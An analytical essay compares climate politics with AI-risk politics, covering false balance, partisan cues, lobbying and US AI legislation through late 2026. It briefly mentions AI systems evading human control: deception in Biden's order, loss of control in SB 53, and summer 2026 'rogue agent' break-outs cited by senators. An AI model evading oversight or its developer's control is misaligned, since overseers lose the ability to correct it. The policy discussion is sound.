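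Brulle and colleagues' model accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in public concern, according to State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University site. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine years contain only 36 quarters, and a model with many possible causes can fit 36 points quite well by luck. Several of the causes also moved together, since Republicans turned against climate bills in the same months that the economy collapsed. It is also unclear whether politicians were influencing voters or responding to them, since politicians may issue press releases about climate change because voters have started asking about it.

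The finding that weather has no effect has held up least well. Two of the researchers did find an effect when they extended the data to 2013. The effect can also differ by political group, which a national average can hide. In Britain, the share of people who named climate change as a political priority rose from 14% in May 2026 to 25% in August, during repeated heatwaves, according to Jones. It rose from 22% to 37% among people who had voted Labour in 2024, but barely changed among voters choosing between Labour and the right-wing party Reform. In California, Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found that living near a wildfire raised support for climate measures in Democratic areas and had almost no effect in Republican ones.

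Other people may influence views on climate change more than the news or the weather does. In a study of American opinion, Magnus found that social pressure had a much larger effect than the media. In one simulation where only right-wing news was available, concern in Democratic counties still rose slightly.

### Balance that misled

For much of this period, American newspapers described scientists as more divided than they were. In "Balance as Bias" (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a random sample of 636 news articles on global warming from The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and The Wall Street Journal between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were causing the warming and the view that it was natural. Another 35% included both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists thought.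 The rest were split almost equally between articles that presented only the human contribution and articles that stressed doubts about it.

Reporters were following the sensible professional rule of quoting both sides of a dispute. The rule misleads when nearly all the experts are on one side, a problem now known as false balance. The Boykoffs studied only articles, but later experiments suggest that false balance affects readers. In 2016 Derek Koehler showed people how many economists agreed or disagreed with a policy. Those who also read one comment from each side thought the economists were more divided, even though they had seen the numbers.

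Maxwell Boykoff found that false balance had largely disappeared from the main American newspapers by 2005 and 2006. In a 2021 study of 4,856 articles from five countries, he and his colleagues judged about 90% of the articles accurate on the human cause of warming. Democrats and Republicans still moved further apart on climate change after false balance declined, so it was probably not the main reason that Americans disagreed.

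### How climate opinion split by party

In the late 1990s, about half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans said so. A Gallup poll during Donald Trump's second term found that 78% of Democrats, 52% of independents and 14% of Republicans saw climate change as a serious threat, according to Green Queen's *In Trump’s America, Only 14% of Republicans Call Climate Change A Threat*.

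Most people can't check climate science for themselves, so they take their lead from politicians they trust. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) attributes much of the division over climate change to this habit. When public concern rose in 2006 and 2007, prominent Republicans such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate bills. Brulle and Jenkins write that other Republicans then began a "drum-beat" of statements questioning how serious the problem was, and concern fell.

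In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republicans became sceptical about climate change largely in reaction to Democrats. They used nearly 200 polls to measure scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to count what politicians of each party were saying in the news. According to Big Think, Republican voters became more sceptical after Democrats spoke up more for climate science, but changes in opinion did not predict what politicians would say next. This is some evidence against the objection that politicians were merely following voters. An experiment in which nearly 3,000 adults read about the scientific consensus together with a message from a Republican or a Democrat pointed the same way.

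If they are right, Al Gore may have hurt support for climate action by being its spokesman. His film raised overall concern for a year, but it also linked climate change to the man Republicans had voted against in 2000. Still, Democrats could hardly have kept quiet, because someone had to propose climate laws.

Many campaigners blame the fossil-fuel industry instead. Exxon's scientists projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed doubts for years. Merkley and Stecula reply, in Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, that there is "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign reached the public in a meaningful way. But the industry could have influenced climate law by persuading Congress, even without persuading the public. In a later study, Brulle found that more than $2 billion was spent on climate lobbying in Washington between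 2000 and 2016, with fossil-fuel companies, utilities and transport firms together outspending environmental groups by about ten to one. Lobbied politicians could then have passed the doubts on to their voters, in which case both explanations are partly true.

### Whether coverage moves legislators

Studies of legislators find that they respond to the news, at least in what they talk about. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) counts how often members of each party spoke about climate change in Congress from 1996 to 2015, and uses software to group their words into themes. The agenda shifted with news stories and outside events, "both for better and for worse". But a count of speeches can overstate how much a legislature cares, because one member can give many of them. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, gave a speech called "Time to Wake Up" almost every week the Senate met, and had given 100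 by May 2015.

Stefaan Walgrave, Stuart Soroka and Michiel Nuytemans compared the attention that the media, parliament and government in Belgium paid to different issues in the 1990s. They found that the media influenced politicians to some extent, and newspapers did so more than television. Parliament was more likely than the government to follow the media. The effect was larger for crime and the environment than for the economy or foreign policy. This is encouraging for people who hope that news about AI will influence lawmakers, but only partly, because governments write most laws.

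The media and Congress may also be reacting to the same things. Xinsheng Liu, Eric Lindquist and Arnold Vedlitz tracked attention to climate change in the American media and Congress from 1969 to 2005. International events, new science and measurements showing that the problem was getting worse drew attention from both. If a summit leads to headlines one week and a hearing the next, the headlines may not have prompted the hearing.

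### What could happen again with AI

Party leaders are already repeating the pattern with AI. In September 2026, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, President Trump called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and compared them to the "Global Warming Scam", which he blamed on Democrats. The BBC reported the posts, and the climate blogger Sinclair (2026) reprinted part of its story in *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!* A gap between liberals and conservatives on AI had already opened by then. Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that it could grow even if Trump said nothing more, because each new warning from a Democrat would push some Republicans the other way.

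Partisan division over AI is less settled than over climate change, and some conservatives want to stop it, including Day (2026) in *The Left Is Right About AI* (The American Conservative). Most AI warnings also come from researchers and executives rather than Democratic politicians. That may keep the issue from becoming as partisan for a while, but scientists were also the first to warn about warming, and climate change still became partisan.

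AI companies have behaved quite differently from oil companies. The climate writer Steffen (2026), in *Is AI digital coal?*, thinks the two crises are similar but points out that Exxon never boasted in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that alarm can serve a company as well as denial can. Official documents on AI from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among its risks. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating the extinction warning and, seconds later, praising the companies' voluntary rules. The release of ChatGPT explains why she took up the warning at least as well as the industry's strategy does, but her praise for voluntary rules is worrying because oil companies avoided binding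 ones for so long.

Cost is the third thing that stopped climate laws, but it may work differently for AI. In 2018 France cancelled a rise in fuel tax after a few weeks of protests by drivers in yellow vests, and in 2025 Canada abolished its carbon charge on consumers. Slowing AI would not raise heating bills, and it might please people who live near a planned data centre. The losses would fall mainly on companies and their investors, and on patients or workers who would have benefited from a better system but will never know it. The BBC reported that the September warnings set off a sell-off in technology shares. A few very rich companies and investors may resist more effectively than millions of drivers who each lose a little, because each has far more at stake and can afford lobbyists.

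### What people use the comparison to argue

Climate sceptics often treat warnings of AI doom as a repeat of what they consider climate scaremongering. In The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), a columnist mocks a documentary that its promoters billed as the *Inconvenient Truth* of the digital age, with a former Google executive as "the Al Gore of AI". Watts Up With That?'s *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare* (2026) attributes the alarm to effective altruism, whose followers fund a good deal of research on extinction risk. The two campaigns do share celebrities predicting disaster, deadlines and demands for global rules, and some climate deadlines have passed without the predicted changes. In 2009 Gore cited a forecast that the Arctic Ocean could be almost free of summer ice within five to seven years, which has not happened.

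Mainstream climate projections turned out to be good, so comparing AI warnings to climate warnings is reassuring only to people who already believe climate change is a false alarm. If the two are alike, the sensible response is to take the central claim about AI seriously and distrust the most dramatic predicted dates.

*Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), a guest post on the same site, Watts Up With That?, argues that national interests largely determine how far governments depart from the scientific assessments, towards alarm on climate change and towards dismissal on AI. This is partly plausible. Countries that import oil and gas gain from a move to renewable energy, exporters such as Saudi Arabia have resisted strong climate agreements for decades, and a country that hopes to lead in AI has a reason not to frighten investors. But the theory can't easily explain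 change within one country. The United States passed its largest climate law in 2022 and repealed much of it in 2025, after a different party had taken power but while its oil fields and rivalry with China remained. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Britain hosted a summit on extreme AI risks in 2023 while hoping to lead the industry.

Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, wants a pragmatic path between catastrophism and complacency. *How to Worry About AI* (Welborn, 2026) reprints a long extract from his essay in the magazine Commonplace. He finds the echoes of 2015 "eerie", including a papal encyclical on each subject, but writes that "neither climate risk nor AI risk is a hoax". He accepted the physics of warming but rejected the weak arguments that it would lead to catastrophe, and he wants to treat AI the same way. He admits that this may just be his habit of mind, which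 would serve him badly if a cataclysm were coming.

His approach suits climate change fairly well because the damage builds up gradually and people can correct some of their mistakes. Whether it suits AI depends on whether the first serious failure would leave anyone able to correct it, and the two sides disagree about that. Even on climate change, his view that pragmatism is winning is debatable, since a UN report in October 2026 put possible warming by 2100 at 2.8°C.

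That figure appears in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), which reverses the comparison. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues think the risk of doom from AI is minuscule, and that the race to build it increases demand for fossil fuels and so worsens climate change, which they consider a real existential risk. Their point about energy doesn't depend on the size of the AI risk. Their argument that this risk is minuscule is weaker. They reason that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AI that matches people at most tasks, so expecting it soon is speculation. But not knowing how something might happen is a reason to be uncertain, not to put its probability close to zero. By the same standard, they would have to drop their claim that climate change is an existential risk, because nobody has a precise roadmap from warming to extinction either.

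People on opposite sides of the climate debate conclude that warnings alone do not overcome concerns about cost. Watts Up With That?'s *The Desperate Attempt to Save the Climate Alarm Narrative* (2026) describes voters as rationally weighing an abstract, distant risk against the immediate cost of heating their homes. Floodlight's *Most in US worry about global warming* notes with regret that most Americans say they worry but vote on other issues. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in October 2023 that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and "can't afford the same delay with AI", according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*.

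Solar panel prices fell by more than 80% in the 2010s, which did more to make clean energy popular than forty years of climate warnings. The warnings contributed to the fall in prices, since governments worried about the climate subsidised the early panels. There is not yet an equally cheap remedy for AI risk.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agreement on AI should be easier to write and check than one on climate change. Only a few companies can train the most powerful AI systems, and they buy their best chips from even fewer suppliers, while billions of people burn fossil fuels and nearly every industry depends on them. The ozone treaty may be a closer model than the climate treaties, because a small number of firms made the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. *Governing the Unprecedented* notes that governments negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol within two years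 of scientists accepting the evidence. But chemists had first warned of the danger in 1974, 13 years before the treaty. It also helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes.

There may not be 13 years to respond to AI. Hopkins (2026) argues in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t* that comparing the size of the two dangers is a waste of time, because the real difference is how fast they arrive. Hansen testified 27 years before the Paris Agreement, while Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI covers only the next ten years. The Ethics Centre, an Australian nonprofit, contrasts the climate institutions that governments have built over forty years with the "handful of underfunded" AI safety institutes. Speed could also help, because voters and politicians have less time to get bored or settle into party positions.

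Climate negotiators can agree on what they are measuring. Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* argues that AI has no equivalent of a temperature record, so countries compete over how to define the risk before they discuss what to do about it. Disagreement also changes how reporters should cover the risk. Giving both sides equal space misrepresented climate science, but experts are divided over whether AI could cause extinction, so quoting only the worried ones would misrepresent expert opinion.

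Finally, climate change does damage that people can see. Britons gave it higher priority during a hot summer, but people can't experience a mild form of extinction. Even visible damage holds people's attention mainly when it happens nearby or to people they know. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, describes a community gathering soon after deadly floods in Nepal. A few people there couldn't reach friends in the region, while others crowded round a phone to look at a meme about a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

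## What lawmakers did after each wave of AI warnings

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of the most capable AI systems after any of the three waves of warnings since 2023. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, when no single warning dominated the news as the extinction statement had in May 2023. Governments have responded fastest with measures that don't need a legislature's vote, such as hearings, summits, executive orders and research institutes.

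### 2023 and 2024: many hearings and a veto

Policy attention to AI grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, counted 88 AI-related bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of the countries it tracks rose from 1,247 to 2,175. These totals cover AI bills and speeches of every kind, so much of the growth may be unrelated to extinction risk.

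When extinction did come up, the discussion often moved to more immediate concerns. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the *Statement on AI Risk*, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs. In July, Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee and warned mainly about biological weapons. That autumn, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums", including one on guarding against doomsday scenarios. The following May, he and three colleagues published a plan that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation and left committees to write the laws.

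Lawmakers drafted proposals after Altman asked for regulation. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing powerful models. In November John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have had developers of the riskiest systems certify that they met federal standards. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) wrongly described Altman's request as having produced no text at all, but little did come of these efforts. By The News International's count, more than 150 AI bills came before a single recent Congress and none became law.

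President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, which did not need Congress's approval. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level no known model had then reached, and to share the results of safety tests. The order does not mention extinction. It comes closest in its definition of the models it covers, which includes those that could evade "human control or oversight" through deception. Much of the rest concerns discrimination, privacy, workers and fraud, and continues work from before ChatGPT, such as the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told a reporter that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had also added to the president's worries.

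Britain acted soonest after the extinction statement, with Rishi Sunak announcing a global summit on AI safety eight days later, on 7 June 2023. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they agreed to no binding limits. Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute to test such models. The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that Sunak's government had announced in April, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. The statement therefore did not start Britain's work on AI, though it may have led the summit to focus on more extreme risks.

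California came closest to passing a law. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut their models down and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's official sponsors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Over the previous month he had signed 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes.

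Lobbying on AI grew as fast as the legislation. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying Washington on AI in 2022 and about 450 in 2023. This lobbying helps explain why the strictest bills failed, but it does little to explain why lawmakers wrote them.

### 2025: safety loses ground in Washington

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which strengthened the argument that regulation would help China. Three weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. France announced €109 billion of investment at the summit. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Within days Britain renamed its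 institute the AI Security Institute but kept it running. The institute's survival is consistent with Downs's issue-attention cycle.

In the meantime, the government in Washington had changed, and so had politicians' level of worry about China, but nobody had refuted the warnings of 2023.

The year's biggest fight in Congress over AI was about who may regulate it. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that ban. Extinction was a small part of the argument. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed the removal, wanted to protect state laws for children and musicians, and many governors objected to losing their powers. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the ban, came closer to the subject of extinction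 when she said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. In December Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Congress did pass one notable law on an AI harm that year, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House approved it 409 to 2. The harm was familiar, victims (many of them teenagers) could testify, and lawmakers did not first have to settle an argument about the technology's future.

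### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was California's second attempt to turn an idea from the 2023 alarm into law. After vetoing the first bill, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Until then, Wiener's new bill had dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added rules for developers along the lines of the report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

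Most of the provisions were older than the bill:

| Provision of SB 53 | Earlier version |
| --- | --- |
| Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Biden's order, October 2023 |
| Large developers must publish a safety framework | Voluntary company policies from 2023, and promises by 16 companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 |
| Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | SB 1047, which allowed 72 hours |
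| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 1047 |
| A public computing cluster | SB 1047 |
| Strictest duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | None in SB 1047, which used training cost |

SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, its shutdown requirement and its yearly outside audits. It requires companies to publish how they plan to address catastrophic risks and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let the state block a release.

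The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Loss of control is the fear behind most warnings of extinction, but the law does not use the word "extinction".

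All of this happened after the alarm of 2023 but before that of September 2026, by which time SB 53 had been in force for eight months. Wiener published his first outline in September 2023, less than four months after the extinction statement, and the organisation behind the statement then helped sponsor SB 1047. This is probably the best evidence that a warning about extinction can lead to a law. But SB 53 became law 28 months after the statement, and it asked much less of companies than the bill Newsom had vetoed. It also helped that leading developers had already promised to do much of what SB 53 requires. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote.

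New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's SB 53.

### Congress after Coxon's resignation

Within three days of Jacob Coxon's thread, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described them as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. But the House had only four working days left before a recess that would last until after the election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of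 urgency.

Some Democrats were also unmoved. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still favoured a select committee on AI, because other committees' staff would then not have to learn the subject.

On 12 September The News International credited Coxon with getting "three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate" behind one bill. They were Thune, by then the Republican majority leader; Klobuchar, a Democrat; and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, who had spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI. The story called Cruz a co-sponsor, but the bill did not exist yet. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Thune and Klobuchar had not released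 their text, which built on their 2023 bill that cleared committee in 2024. Cruz was working on it with them.

Coxon can't have started this effort, though the thread may have given senators a reason to hurry. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September, two days after the thread, that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Senators rarely negotiate a complicated bill in two days.

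The draft was stricter than the 2023 version, which had relied on companies to certify themselves. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could also have blocked unsafe models and that federal rules would have overridden state AI laws. The stricter terms are a sign that concern about AI had grown since 2023, but the summer's break-outs could explain them as easily as the September warnings.

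The momentum lasted less than a week. A day after her first report, Gold found senators divided over how far to go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). On 15 September the Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, told reporters he saw no proposal close to getting a vote. The next day Everett and Gold wrote that the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut" (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could now consider the bill only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. There is no sign that anyone had introduced the bill by early December, and by then Democrats were planning for 2027.

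Most of the other proposals that lawmakers promoted in those weeks were older than the alarm as well:

| Proposal | First public version | What it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thune and Klobuchar | November 2023 | Require developers to show reasonable precautions; allow the government to block unsafe models (2026 draft) |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | September 2025 | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
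| Obernolte and Trahan (FRONTIER Act) | June 2026 | Require published safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Lieu and Moran | July 2026 | Require a "kill switch"; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Sanders and Casar | Announced September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Cantwell | October 2026 | Give the federal government a role in testing AI |

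Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, writes that the warnings "breathed new life" into such bills, which seems right. Hawley and Blumenthal, for example, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs. But in their letter they cited the summer's incidents as the reason, arguing that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about what AI could do to computer systems. This fits Birkland's account of focusing events better than it fits the theory that extinction headlines drive legislation.

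Only the Sanders and Casar proposal directly addresses extinction risk. The FRONTIER Act mostly concerns disclosure. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the June draft would write existing federal programmes into law. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks before Coxon resigned, Ted Lieu justified his proposed kill switch as a way to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

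These were among dozens of AI bills that members had introduced, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The only one with a plausible chance of passing before the election was about electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* called it "relatively toothless". Congressional leaders were willing to spend their remaining days before the election on the cost of running data centres, even though extinction was in the headlines.

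Republican leaders gave China as their main reason for not doing more. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, but a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead. Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Senator Thom Tillis disagreed with the word "hoax" but still wanted industry to write the first rules. The administration still took some steps. Hawley said it was already testing some models informally. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October a new body called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time, commissioned a report on AI risks, including control of models, and assigned the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting.

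On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She had not been part of the Thune–Klobuchar talks and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. On the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would help people who can prove they were injured, so it would do little about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

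### Campaign money and the midterm elections

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation were spending heavily on elections well before September. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) reported in June that the debate was already bringing tens of millions of dollars into the midterm campaigns. Most of the money went through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

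The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one federal law to replace state rules. Its largest target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group spent $8.2 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

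By October the group was losing financial support. Hashim and Irwin reported that it had received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff. It had also given $200,000 in support to Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-author of the kill-switch bill, despite opposing strict rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described AI super PACs as changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash.

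Groups that favour regulation ended up spending more. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide updated three days after the election, lists totals of $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for the safety groups and what Gage calls AI populists, who object mainly to who controls the technology. Anthropic, itself an AI company, gave $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action (not the British pollster with a similar name), so this was not simply a contest between the industry and its critics. Critics who regard the warnings as a business strategy could point to that donation, though supporters could answer that the money backed rules that would bind Anthropic too.

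Democrats won both houses on 3 November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First as calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the results by party suggest that the Democrats' wider success is a simpler explanation. The table counts the races that Gage names for Public First's network and two industry groups, leaving out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

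| Who backed the candidate | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First's network | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future and Alliance for a Better Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 6 |

Every Democrat won and nearly every Republican lost, regardless of which side's money supported them. In Florida's 25th district, where the two sides backed opposing candidates, the industry's Democrat beat the safety network's Republican. All 11 of the populist groups' targets lost, but that count includes Jon Husted of Ohio twice, and nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. Gage also warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the swing to the Democrats.

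Voters decided against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question didn't separate AI from data centres, which affect people's electricity bills. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

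Alarm about AI entered some election campaigns. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". His Republican opponent, who had about $1 million of industry support, lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. He is one of the few legislators to get a law on catastrophic AI risk passed.

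### Who leads the debate

Hardly anyone has measured whether coverage of AI leads to legislation. The closest study is Daniel Schiff's from 2024, which compared about five million Twitter posts about AI by the American public with posts by members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. When the public talked more about AI, members of Congress tended to follow, but only when the discussion was about AI's economic effects, not ethics. If that still holds, job losses should move Congress more than warnings of extinction do. However, the study measured tweets, which take a politician far less effort than a bill, and its data predate ChatGPT.

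Swedish politicians have contributed less than academics to the newspaper debate about AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, companies 15 and politicians 14. Politicians wrote none of the 11 pieces that were mainly about long-term risks, a category that included hypothetical dangers as well as extinction. Most of the politicians' pieces did not argue about risk at all.

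The study has some weaknesses. Its breakdown by type of risk leaves two of the 14 pieces by politicians unaccounted for. Each coder read a different set of articles, and the paper reports no check on whether the coders would have agreed. One person wrote all four of the mathematicians' pieces on long-term risk, and no computer scientist wrote any. The number of articles a group publishes also doesn't measure its influence on government. Still, the result is striking in Sweden, where voters took their views on computers and robots from the parties in the 1980s and 1990s, according to earlier research that Bruinsma and colleagues cite. They suggest that the important political decisions have moved to the European Union. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, but the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before any of the warnings in this history.

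They also cite evidence that policy debates influence news coverage. Lu Xian and colleagues found that coverage of generative AI jumped during policy debates as well as after technical breakthroughs.

### What alarm contributed, and what could pass in 2027

There is evidence both that alarm produces little beyond statements and that it opens the way for law. Dozens of members of Congress demanded action in September 2026, but three weeks later the leading bill had stalled. The international declarations were not binding. In California, however, advocates used a moment of attention to push for a bill, and after it failed, they returned with another that passed.

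These cases are consistent with each other if alarm affects policy slowly. In Kingdon's terms, the 2023 warnings helped establish a problem, and specialists took two years to produce a proposal that a governor would sign. When the 2026 warnings came, lawmakers already had several proposals ready, but the president was hostile and few legislative days remained. If alarm does work slowly, it is too early to call the September warnings a failure. But this explanation also makes it easy to credit a warning with a law, because almost any law will follow some alarm if the delay allowed is long enough. A fairer test is whether the next federal law contains anything that was not in the drafts from before September.

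Writing the day after the election, Hashim predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He argues that safety groups' wins will make members less afraid of industry money. That depends on members seeing the results as a verdict on AI. The pattern of results by party does not support that view, though members may hold it anyway. He also argues that a large Democratic majority will need fewer compromises, an argument that does not depend on alarm about AI.

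Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating in late November how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress. A select committee could give AI a permanent place on the agenda after news coverage declines. It could also cause delay, and Solender had found in September that some House members disliked the idea because the panel might compete with existing committees.

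Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats there and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators and Trump's signature to pass a bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.
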